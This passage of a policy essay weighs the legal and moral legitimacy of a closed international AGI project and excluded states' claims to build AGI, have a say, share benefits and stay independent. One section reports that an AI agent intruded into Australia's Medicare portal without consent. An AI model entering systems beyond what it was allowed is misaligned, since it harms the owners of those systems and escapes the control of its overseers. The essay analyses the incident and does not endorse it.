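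The premise about consent has one large exception. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose binding measures on every member if it finds a threat to peace. In 2004, for example, Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists. A ban on AGI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The excluded states accepted this procedure when they joined the UN, so their legal objection to such a ban would be weak. Their complaint about power would remain, since the five permanent members could exempt themselves.

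### Refusing to sell chips and attacking data centres

Without the Council, the legality of a ban depends mainly on how its supporters enforce it. The Nicaragua case involved both economic pressure and force. The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached its duty not to intervene when it trained, armed and financed the contras, a rebel army. The court treated coercion as the defining feature of unlawful intervention.

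The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The judges did not treat these measures as unlawful intervention, because a state has no general duty to keep trading with another. However, they found that the embargo broke a commercial treaty between the two countries.

| Action against a state outside the treaty | Likely legal position |
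|---|---|
| Refusing to sell it chips | Lawful, unless a trade agreement requires otherwise |
| Pressing other suppliers to refuse as well | Disputed; stronger pressure looks more like coercion |
| Sabotaging its computers remotely | Probably unlawful; a use of force if the physical damage is serious |
| Seizing chips on its territory | Unlawful without its consent |
| Bombing a data centre | Unlawful, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority |

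Forethought's embargo on states that are not in good standing falls mostly in the upper part of the table. China has challenged American chip controls at the World Trade Organization, and the United States has replied that the controls concern its national security, so it is disputed whether trade rules limit such an embargo. An excluded state could also argue that the Nicaragua ruling is a poor fit for this case. Nicaragua could sell its sugar elsewhere, but a state cut off by every maker of an essential machine has no other supplier. The judges had no reason to consider a seller with that much control. On Pettit's definition, such a seller dominates its customers whether or not the law allows it to refuse them.

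The "protective actions" in the MIRI draft are much harder to defend. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an imminent attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike and affirmed Iraq's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology.

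A defender of the MIRI draft could answer that with superintelligence, the last chance to act may come months before any attack. Some lawyers count the loss of that chance as one factor in judging whether an attack is imminent. But if that factor alone were enough, any state that feared the project could use the same argument to justify bombing it.

A state might plead necessity for sabotage that falls short of force. This doctrine can excuse a breach of law when the breach is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, but not if the state helped to create that peril. That would be a problem for the United States or China if either had spent years racing to build superintelligence before sabotaging someone else's attempt.

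A treaty member has fewer grounds for complaint, because it accepted the rules when it signed. Pettit likewise does not regard treaty constraints as domination if a people freely accepts them. But the acceptance has to be real. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one party obtained it by threatening unlawful force. No similar rule voids a treaty obtained by economic pressure, so a state that signed because it could not otherwise buy chips would probably still be bound.

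### An intrusion that has already happened

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by using websites and running code. Forethought would include Australia among the allies that found its coalition, but being an ally did not keep American AI development out of Australia's public systems.

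Under the Nicaragua test, the intrusion was probably not an unlawful intervention, because nobody was trying to coerce Australia into changing a policy. It may still have breached Australia's sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether an intrusion can do so without coercion. France holds that an unauthorized intrusion into its computer systems can. Britain has said it sees no separate rule of that kind.

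The United States also might not be responsible, because OpenAI is a private company and a government does not normally answer for a company's conduct. The Nicaragua judges refused to attribute all of the contras' abuses to the United States, even though it had armed and financed the contras, because they found no proof that it controlled the operations concerned. Australia would therefore have to show that American officials directed the agent or failed to take reasonable care to prevent harm from their territory.

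Under a government-run AGI project, by contrast, a similar intrusion would be the government's own act, because an agent operated by a state body acts for the state. Foreign victims would have a clearer defendant, but one much better able to ignore them. The incident also gives modest support to the premise about interference, since it shows that an AI developer in one country can enter another country's public systems without that country's consent, even without superintelligence.

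### Who should have a say?

If AI development in one country can harm people in another, perhaps those people should have a vote on it. Robert Goodin defended a principle of this kind in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that giving a vote only to the people a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who can vote. He concluded that the electorate should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world. He added that if this is unworkable, a state should at least have less power to affect outsiders.

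The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them applies unusually well to AGI, because most decisions affect foreigners only slightly, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill them. The principle also has well-known problems. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer affects them all deeply, but none of them should have a vote on it. Anyone who uses the principle has to explain why a state's AI programme is more like a factory that pollutes a shared river than like her decision. The risk that a loss of control would kill people in other countries is a good reason to see it that way, but lost markets are a weaker one, since no country has a right never to be outcompeted.

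Many of Goodin's critics prefer a narrower principle, that people should have a say in the rules they are subject to. On that view, every state should have a say in the MIRI draft, because any state that breaks the draft's limits could be bombed, whether or not it has signed. But the principle would not entitle foreigners to a say in a purely American project that banned nothing abroad, however much it changed their lives.

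An embargo is a harder case. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state must justify them to both. David Miller replied that border controls don't coerce foreigners, because they prevent one action and leave others open. By Miller's reasoning, a country that refuses to sell chips isn't coercing anyone either, because it closes only one option. But the United States also requires foreign companies to obtain a licence for some chips they make abroad with American technology, which subjects those companies to American rules in their own countries. In a later article, Goodin used extraterritorial laws like this one to argue that the narrower principle, too, may require a nearly worldwide electorate.

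An excluded state has its best claim to a vote on the risks that the project imposes on everyone and the limits that it enforces on outsiders. It has a much weaker claim to a vote on how members divide their profits or which commercial products they sell.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standards

A vote is only one way to make an institution answerable. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed a more practical test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to make rules and seek compliance, and if those it addresses have moral reasons to comply that do not depend on agreeing with each rule. They think that a global democracy is out of reach for now and that to demand full justice would leave the world with no institutions at all. Their standards are:

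- the continuing consent of democratic states;
- minimal moral acceptability, which means that the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights;
- comparative benefit, which means that it does better than feasible alternatives;
- integrity, which means that it follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals;
- enough openness for outsiders to judge all this, challenge it and hold the institution to account.

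Forethought's coalition would begin with the consent of nine democracies, which is enough for rules that apply only to its members. If it also used an embargo to govern India and Brazil, it would need their consent too, because they are democracies that would be subject to its rules.

The MIRI draft does worse on consent. Its ordinary parties can't block amendments. A state that left would remain liable to attack, and consent it can't safely withdraw is hardly continuing consent. Buchanan and Keohane are also wary of relying on the consent of weak states, which may have no acceptable alternative to signing.

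A closed project does better on the comparison of benefits. It could pass this standard despite being unfair if it greatly reduced the chance of catastrophe and no broader arrangement were feasible. It would fail if it could admit more states without becoming much slower or less safe, or if exclusion provoked a secret rival project.

Openness is the hardest standard to meet for a project whose safety depends on secrecy. The project can't publish model weights, and it might have to hide the location of its data centres. But it could publish its reasons for continuing or pausing, let outside auditors examine its safety tests, and let a state that loses its good standing appeal to a neutral panel. Forethought's draft includes no such appeal. Adding one would slow the project only slightly, so urgency is a weak reason for leaving it out.

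In a separate 2004 article on the preventive use of force, Buchanan and Keohane proposed that a state should present its evidence to an international body before attacking and face an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if the attack proved unjustified. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft could not provide an impartial review, because the United States and China would judge their own attacks. A panel that excluded both countries would be closer to what Buchanan and Keohane proposed.

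### Does sovereignty include a right to endanger others?

The sovereignty objection assumes that a state may build whatever it has not agreed to give up. Supporters of a ban can reject that assumption, usually by citing the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941, the arbitrators ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. Supporters can argue that this limit on sovereignty should apply all the more to a technology that might kill everyone.

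The details of the case give less support to a closed project. Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence of injury, but the danger from AGI is a forecast that experts dispute. They also let the smelter keep operating under controls on its emissions. The closest equivalent for AI would be shared safety limits with independent monitoring. Most importantly, the duty applies to every state, so if building AGI in Brazil is too dangerous, the United States needs to explain why building it in Virginia is safe enough.

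Pettit reaches a similar result by a different argument. He limits a people's "sovereign liberties" to choices that all peoples can make at the same time without harming others. This limit excludes the freedom to unilaterally exploit shared resources or contribute to global harms such as climate change. If any attempt to build AGI gravely endangers other countries, nobody has a sovereign liberty to build it, including the project's members, and the complaint about the ban fails.

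This reasoning supports a halt for everyone far better than it supports a monopoly. A monopolist could claim to act as a trustee, like a police force that carries weapons so that others don't have to. People accept a police force because they can control it through courts and elections. To defend itself this way, the project would have to give outsiders some control, which would also answer much of the complaint about power.

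### Do governments speak for their peoples?

Many of the governments that invoke their people's right to self-determination did not win a free election. For Pettit, a state's independence matters only because citizens can't control their state if foreigners do. A dictatorship that demands AGI in the name of its people therefore has a poor claim to it, and might use it to make its rule permanent. Young similarly criticizes non-interference because it can protect a government that dominates women or minorities at home.

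This point weakens a dictator's claim to build AGI, but it does much less to answer the complaint about power. People living under a dictatorship gain nothing from being subject to another power they can't control. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges Pettit's view that only states representing their citizens can validly object to domination from outside. The point also doesn't apply to Brazil, India or South Africa, electoral democracies that a small coalition would leave out. If the project's members worry about empowering autocrats, they could make democracy a condition of membership and apply it consistently.

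Finally, supporters of a closed project can say that legal equality has never meant equal power. Five states have a veto in the Security Council, and the International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by economic size. This is a sound reply to a government that demands the same influence as the United States, but the complaint about power concerns power that outsiders can't control. A small state can live beside a stronger one if there are limits on the stronger state that it can't remove alone.

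The Nicaragua case shows how weak those limits can already be. The United States refused to take part in the hearings on the merits, lost, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1991, a new Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim for compensation.

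## The objection from the Global South

Any excluded state, rich or poor, can complain about domination or about a ban it never accepted. Governments in the Global South have a further complaint based on their history. Foreigners once ruled most of these countries, and after independence richer states often controlled their access to advanced technology. Under a closed AGI project, they would be expected to accept a lower position again, this time in access to a technology that may determine which countries grow rich and which can defend themselves.

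Most of the nine countries that would found Forethought's coalition once ruled colonies overseas, and none is a former colony in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. But colonial history doesn't separate founders neatly from outsiders, since South Korea, which would be a founder, was a Japanese colony until 1945.

In September 2026, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also reported that 128 delegations raised AI in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022. Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, had called in May for investment in local engineers and institutions so that developing countries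 could shape how AI is used, according to iAfrica's *Zambia and China Push for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Forum*. In these remarks, both officials asked for influence over AI rather than the chance to build AGI.

### Restraint after others have advanced

American and Chinese developers reached the frontier without asking anyone's permission. Under a closed project, one or both of their governments would use that lead to stop others from following. This is the core of the development argument, which has a precedent in climate policy.

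In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan of the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, describe India's argument at the 2015 Paris climate conference. India was the world's third-largest carbon emitter and still relied on coal to reduce poverty. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that rich countries should make the most ambitious cuts because they bore historical responsibility and had the most room to cut. The parties largely accepted this in the Paris Agreement, which calls on developed countries to lead with absolute cuts across their economies and only encourages developing countries to move in that direction.

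The same principle in AI would make the leading developers stop first. Under a closed project, the states furthest behind would stop while those furthest ahead continued. Even the halt that the MIRI researchers propose would stop American and Chinese companies while they were ahead.

The comparison with climate has limits. Carbon emissions use up a shared budget, so India could say that rich countries had already used part of its share. Training a model in Virginia uses up nothing comparable. Each country can also emit some carbon safely, but if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, there is no safe quota. The development argument is a good reason for the leading countries to accept the limits they set for others and to compensate countries that abstain, but not for more countries to take the same risk.

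Even a temporary ban could leave a lasting gap. If AGI let members' economies grow by 10% a year while outsiders' grew by 4% (both figures are invented), the ratio of members' output to outsiders' would about triple in twenty years. Lifting the ban would not close that gap. But outsiders' economies would also have more than doubled, so whether the ban had harmed them depends partly on whether they care about poverty or about their wealth relative to members. A government concerned about its military or bargaining power has good reason to care about relative wealth.

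For economic growth alone, a country may need access to AI more than ownership of it. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade if they quickly improve electricity, connectivity and skills. A country needs these improvements whoever builds the AI. The International Monetary Fund estimated a much smaller gain for Sub-Saharan Africa, where AI could enlarge the economy by about 4% over ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year.

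Experts at a 2024 discussion said that rich countries worry about "misuse" of AI, while poorer countries worry about "missed use", meaning that restrictions will stop them from using it for development. New America's *AI, Sovereignty, and Global Inequality* (2024), which summarizes the discussion, adds that a growing number of people reject this contrast because citizens of poorer countries also care about rights such as privacy.

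### Six harms and what causes them

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that advanced AI would harm these countries more than others. The paper, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, concerns systems that could do economically valuable work at least as well as people and might arrive within five to ten years. It describes six harms and links them to weaknesses that many Global South countries share. These are forecasts, so their value depends on whether each causal step is plausible.

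The economic claim is the most convincing. Many poorer countries sell cheap labour abroad, in factories, call centres and software offices. If AI can do that work for less, companies in rich countries will take it back. Abungu and colleagues expect office work to go first and factory work later, as robots improve. The damage would vary by country, since the Philippines depends on call centres while the Congo exports copper and cobalt, which an AI boom might make more valuable. The jobs would disappear whoever owned the AI, though the profits from a Filipino AGI could support the country's former call centre workers. This harm supports the claim to a share more than the claim to build.

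The paper's case about war starts from the conflicts already under way in Africa, which had around 31 involving a government in 2020. Autonomous weapons would let commanders attack without risking soldiers and would give untrained fighters skills such as accurate aim. Armed groups without an AI industry at home could get these weapons from foreign powers, much as critics accuse Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of supplying drones in Sudan. Because the danger comes from AI spreading too widely, a closed project would help if it kept its systems out of weapons, but it would make matters worse if its members armed the sides they favoured. Excluded states would have no vote on which of these the project did.

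Repression also depends on who gets the technology. AI makes surveillance cheap, and a machine may be less likely than a soldier to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, so a dictator would need fewer people to cooperate. Abungu and colleagues think Global South countries are especially exposed because many have a history of dictatorship, weak courts and poor data protection. A history of dictatorship is weaker evidence than they suggest. Only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship in 1977, but Uruguay and Chile, which were under military rule then, are now stable democracies. Weak courts are a better reason for concern, because people under surveillance need somewhere to challenge it. The risk of repression counts against giving every government a right to build AGI.

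The claim about manipulation is the least convincing. Surveys find that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do. People in much of the Global South also have less schooling, which research links to belief in false information. But the survey respondents probably didn't leave school early, and adults who can't read are unlikely to use chatbots much unless they can speak to them. Manipulation is still a real risk for anyone who relies on a foreign AI, so governments have a reason to want the right to test it.

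Abungu and colleagues argue that AI trained mostly on Western text will spread Western values. They cite a study of two early OpenAI models, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than its predecessor, GPT-3. The study's researchers attributed the change to a stage of training in which people rate a model's responses. Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a model on local data would change its basic outlook, but their own example suggests otherwise. If OpenAI's raters could shift a model's values that far, raters in Dakar probably could too. A closed project might not let them try, though, so the cultural harm mainly supports the claim to independence.

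The sixth harm is mass death caused by an AI that nobody can control. People in rich countries would die too, but Abungu and colleagues make a distinctive point about fairness, which is that people in the Global South could die because of a technology that others built mainly for their own benefit. Giving money to countries in the Global South would not resolve that complaint, but giving them a say in whether to take the risk would.

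Abungu and colleagues want governments to act before such AI exists, because they expect national laws to work badly afterwards. Users can get around a blocked website, and the data centres that run the AI may be abroad. In late 2024 they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how AI was being used in its own country. They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI and coalitions to press Western governments and companies. A centralized project would give such coalitions a single body to lobby, but that body would face no pressure from competitors.

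### Owning or renting

In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay for Pakistan's Express Tribune, Zeeshan Ahmad asks whether the Global South will own AI or only rent it. He compares American offers of AI with earlier offers of nuclear technology, which came with expertise that he says was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction."

Ahmad's evidence includes the Pressler Amendment, a 1985 American law that allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear bomb. Presidents did so while Pakistan was helping to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and stopped in 1990, the year after that army left. Pakistan had a weapons programme, so the United States had a reason to cut off aid, but the timing supports Ahmad's view that access lasts only as long as the supplier needs the customer.

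He sees the same weakness in AI. He argues that when Washington withdrew two American models from foreign users in June 2026, universities and companies that had built their work around those models learned that they held only a licence. He also criticizes the American offer of "sovereign" AI that runs on American chips and models under American rules, because he thinks Washington can take back the sovereignty it grants this way.

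More is at stake when public services depend on the supplier. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, asks what would happen to hospitals, welfare payments or power grids if an American cloud company switched them off. African governments have noticed the problem. A continental declaration from an April 2025 summit in Kigali makes sovereignty a guiding principle for African AI. Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, has said that AI is too important to import because it shapes "what you think, how you think, and how you operate".

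Relying on foreign AI can be a good deal. Most countries import their aircraft and much of their medicine, and using someone else's model costs far less than training one. The arrangement becomes dangerous when there is only one supplier, which can cut off access without notice. A Kenyan company can now choose between American and Chinese models or download one with open weights, but a centralized project would be the only supplier of the most capable AI.

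Ownership is also a matter of degree. Anthony points out that even the leading AI powers mostly don't own their whole supply chains. Poorer countries could own the part that matters most to them and rent the rest. Singapore, for example, put more than $50 million into a language model for Southeast Asia but was open to training models in data centres abroad. This approach may work less well with AGI, because if one system can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be no separate part worth owning.

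### What bargaining power they have

Abungu, Malonza and Adan argued in 2023 that some Global South countries could affect the risk of catastrophe by hosting large data centres, supplying the workers who rate AI responses, modifying open models and shaping treaties. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, including one ranked 75th in the world. Its developers contributed 24.2% of the AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, compared with 14% for American developers.

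A closed project would remove much of this influence. The three researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would bar India from the best chips, but Forethought's draft treaty would give only members the right to buy them. The project could also keep its data centres at home and use AI to rate responses. Stopping people in India from modifying open models they already have would be harder.

Influence over treaties might last longer. TRIPS, a 1994 trade agreement, required countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As AIDS spread, African governments and allies including Brazil and India demanded more freedom to put public health first. In 2001, World Trade Organization members confirmed that a government could license a company to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. In 2003, they let countries without drug factories import copies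 made under such licenses.

The same concession would be harder to win for AI. A patent discloses how an invention works, so an Indian factory could make the drug once it had a licence. Model weights are secret, and a government can't license a company to copy something neither has seen. The campaign also took until 2003, nine years after the patent agreement, to help countries without factories, and AGI might arrive in less time than that.

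Exclusion could still make a project less safe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan warn that if governments believe highly capable AI is essential for development, they may support weaker international rules and use lax data and labour laws to attract AI companies. Governments may also distrust rules that they had to fight to discuss. These reactions are a greater problem for the halt proposed by the MIRI researchers, which needs worldwide inspections, than for a coalition that controls the supply of chips. Excluded states would therefore have more bargaining power against a halt that also binds those leading in AI than against a monopoly.

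### Governments that want different things

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) sort countries into four types by what they can do with AI and what they want from it. Cai and Guan don't discuss the four claims, so the last column of the table is an inference from the strategies they describe.

| Type | Examples | Strategy | Main weakness | Likely priority |
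|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda | Treat AI as development policy; negotiate through the African Union | Plans without enough money, computing power or staff | A share |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | Adapt foreign rules through ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Guidelines that don't bind anyone | A say and independence |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia | Develop their own rules and technology | National ambitions that may clash with speaking for others | To build and remain independent |
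| External-embedding | Fiji, most Caribbean states | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Costs of compliance that may come before any benefit | A share, and a say through the UN |

Countries in the Global South differ widely in resources. Cai and Guan count 296 data centres in India, 19 in Kenya and 3 in Rwanda, though these counts don't reflect the centres' size. They conclude that the Global South is unlikely to soon become a third bloc alongside the United States and China, and expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as cheaper computing power and data in local languages.

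The G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, already seeks a say in how AI is governed and a share of its benefits. According to WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026), António Guterres thanked the group for supporting a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which are meant to give every country an equal voice. He also stressed the importance of its support for a fund to build AI skills and infrastructure. These measures would not help any country build AGI.

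On other questions, these governments' aims conflict. India and Saudi Arabia want capability, and a low limit on training would hold them back. Kenya and Rwanda need affordable access, which a project could offer without giving up any control. Others want the frontrunners in AI restrained. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned at the UN that poorly governed AI could displace workers and expose critical systems. A country with almost no computing power loses little if everyone has to stop. Kenya belongs in two of these groups, because it also signed the September call for control of frontier models. A coalition could exploit the divisions by selling shares to Saudi Arabia and cheap access to Rwanda, which would leave India to object almost alone.

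Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, objects to great-power privilege in general. In September, in a broad attack on the UN's failure to prevent war, he told the General Assembly that it had to choose "sovereignty or subordination" and said the Security Council veto had given great powers the privilege of folly (Veja, *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*). The speech suggests that Brazil would resent a ban on AGI imposed by the Council, even a lawful one.

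China presents itself as a champion of these countries. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in May that AI must not become a "game" for a few wealthy countries (Global Times, *China calls for preventing AI from becoming ‘a game’ for a few wealthy countries at UN*). But a joint project between China and the United States would include only those two countries.

Cai and Guan also argue that capability matters more than formal participation. Adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy, they say, but enabling them to test models or obtain computing power is much harder. This view suits China, which offers training and open models, and a report launched at China's own AI conference is not a neutral source. Still, a minister whose staff can't test a model will struggle to use a vote on its safety, though without a vote the minister may have no way to object when the supplier withdraws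 its help.

### More urgent problems

A health minister who is short of vaccines may see little reason to discuss AGI. Participants in the New America discussion said that many countries don't need high-performance models for their immediate problems, and that Africa risked building capacity that didn't match local needs. They were a small group of experts, but the cost of frontier AI supports their concern. Leicht estimates that a frontier AI effort would cost $500 billion, which is more than Nigeria's annual GDP.

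This is a good reason for most of these countries not to build AGI, but they still have an interest in who does. Wages, war and repression are already problems, and AGI could make them worse. A government that stays silent because it has no staff to spare has not consented. Most of what Abungu and colleagues recommend, such as a small expert group and joint diplomacy, would also take little money from a health budget.

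The objection therefore weakens the claim to build and strengthens the claim to a share, because the money could pay for clinics and electricity. It has little effect on the other two claims, because a country can want a say over a danger, or protection from a foreign power, without treating AGI as a higher priority than malaria.

### Would a closed project protect them?

If AI killed everyone, rich and poor countries would lose equally. In a smaller disaster, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on power grids, countries with few hospitals and little money in reserve would suffer most. Supporters of a closed project can therefore argue that if it made disaster less likely, these countries would be safer without having to pay for it.

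That gives them a strong reason to want fewer and more careful developers, but a weaker reason to accept having no say, because a right to audit the project or call for a pause would slow it much less than a vote on its daily business.

Including poorer countries might make the project more cautious. The founders would collect most of the profits, which gives them a reason to hurry, while a country with a tiny share and weak hospitals has more to lose from an accident. But a government that hopes for a century of development in a decade may also want to hurry. Which motive is stronger probably depends on the country and on how well its officials understand the risk.

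If more developers mean more danger, the safety argument defeats any country's claim to build AGI, whether the country is rich or poor. It strengthens excluded countries' claim to a say over the risks and does not affect their claim to a share of the benefits. It also does not defeat their claim to independence, because a project that never lost control of its AI could still use it against them.

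## The proposal to share benefits with states that abstain

The safety argument against letting every country build AGI does not rule out a compromise in which all countries share its benefits. Excluded states would promise to abstain from developing AGI or training AI above a set limit, and the project would give them benefits in return. Brazil, for example, would receive chips, access to AI or cash in exchange for giving up the chance to build its own frontier model.

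Under this proposal, excluded states give up their claim to build AGI in return for a share of the project's benefits. Their claims to a say in the project and to independence remain unsettled. Whether the exchange is fair depends mainly on what the project shares and how it sets the amount.

### What the project could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three motives for sharing. The first is to speed up growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside influence. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state can use benefits to win allies and customers, or to persuade others to accept safety rules and stay out of a race.

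Sharing benefits with states in exchange for abstention has a geopolitical motive, which can conflict with self-determination. If a government uses AI aid to change another country's policy, it would consider the change a success, but anyone who supported the aid to make the recipient more independent would consider it a failure.

The study also sorts the benefits into resources, access and money. Resources are the inputs to AI development, such as compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. They help meet a state's claim to build AI, and chips that the state owns also support its independence. But sharing chips is risky for a project that wants other states to abstain, because a state could use them to train a forbidden model. Dennis and colleagues also warn that with more competitors near the frontier, developers may feel pressure to skip safety tests. The project could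 rent out monitored computing time instead, but it could then withdraw that time at will. Each resource is also of little use without the others. A state needs engineers to use its chips, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022.

Access means using AI that the project has built. It helps meet a state's claim to a share of the benefits, because a ministry can use a model without training one. But a system that helps a health ministry might also help someone design a pathogen or run mass surveillance. Keeping the model on the project's servers limits such misuse but leaves the state dependent on the project. Publishing the weights would end that dependence but also remove the limit on misuse.

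Access also has to be affordable. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, more than a fifth of average income in a low-income country. The price of using a model of a given ability has been falling fast, but lower prices don't help people who are offline, and only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Sharing money is the most direct way to meet the claim to a share, because a government can spend it on anything, including AI. It also spreads less dangerous technology than other ways of sharing benefits do. The dangers are political, since payments to a government may enrich a corrupt ruler, and payments straight to citizens let foreigners decide who in the country gets what. The money could come from taxes on AI profits, from a global fund that owns shares in AI companies, or from a "windfall clause", under which companies promise in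 advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

The project can't take back the help that does most for a state's independence, such as chips the state owns or weights it has downloaded. None of the three kinds of help gives the recipient a vote in the project.

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues raise five difficulties with benefit-sharing in general, some of which matter more under a closed project than in today's market. One is that sharing may be redundant if AI spreads without it. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, an open model from Meta, hundreds of millions of times, which was good evidence of such spread. But sharing would not be redundant under a closed project, which would keep its best AI off the market.

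Sharing may also be intractable because somebody has to pay for it. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. Sharing benefits may increase risks in the ways already described. Leading states may also refuse to share whatever gives them a strategic advantage, so they are likely to become less generous as AI becomes more important.

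Of the proposal's difficulties, coercion applies most clearly to a closed project. Dennis and colleagues describe a leading state that restricts trade in a technology the market would otherwise have spread, then offers to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Brazil might see a closed project's offer this way, as a demand that it give something up to get back part of what it could have bought. A supporter would reply that AGI would never have reached Brazil safely through the market, so the project has taken nothing away. Who is right depends on how dangerous an open race would have been.

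### Stafford and Trager's model

No world government would enforce such a bargain, so both sides would need continuing reasons to keep it. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) used a mathematical model to work out when each side would have such reasons. Their precedent is the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology.

The model has two players, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of ordinary AI discoveries, and the gap is how many more the leader has. In every round, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery at the frontier may be a breakthrough that the paper calls transformative AI, which stands in for AGI here. In every later round, the state that made the breakthrough first receives a prize and the other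 incurs a penalty, and neither can change this outcome.

Ordinary discoveries also bring benefits. If only one state has a discovery, it gets the whole benefit, but if both states have it, each gets half. When the leader shares a discovery, it therefore loses exactly as much as the laggard gains.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, it ends permanently and the race resumes. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first under the pact, and the laggard gets a stream of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting.

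In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a round, the prize is 1 and the penalty is 4. Both states discount the future by 5% a round, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 20 today. Handing over a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a round, or 9 in total. Losing the breakthrough instead of winning it would lower that payoff by 5 a round, or 100 in total at the time of the loss. The leader will hand over many discoveries to avoid that loss, but only if the loss is a real possibility.

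Whether both states keep the pact depends on how many discoveries separate them. When the laggard is one discovery behind, it breaks the pact because its chance of overtaking the leader is too good to give up the race. When it is two behind, both states keep the pact. When it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

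Lower stakes can make agreement harder. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any distance, but the leader would never share because it has less to fear from a race.

The results also depend on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth very little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out on its own, so the leader gives it nothing. If they are worth a great deal, both states race however large the gap. The leader will share with a hopelessly distant laggard only when the laggard would otherwise keep experimenting and its accidents would do enough harm that the leader prefers to share benefits to get it to stop. A country with no compute can't cause that kind of accident, so it would get nothing in this case either.

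Stafford and Trager also considered a deal in which the leader gives the laggard cash instead of technology. The laggard then stands still while the leader advances, until the gap is so wide that the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race shortly before the payments stop. A leader that foresees the laggard's return will stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until neither side would sign the deal in the first place. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. Under some other conditions, cash works where technology doesn't. Cash is safe to share, but it doesn't keep the recipient close enough to the frontier to punish a broken promise.

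For some parameter values, the pact holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, or if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

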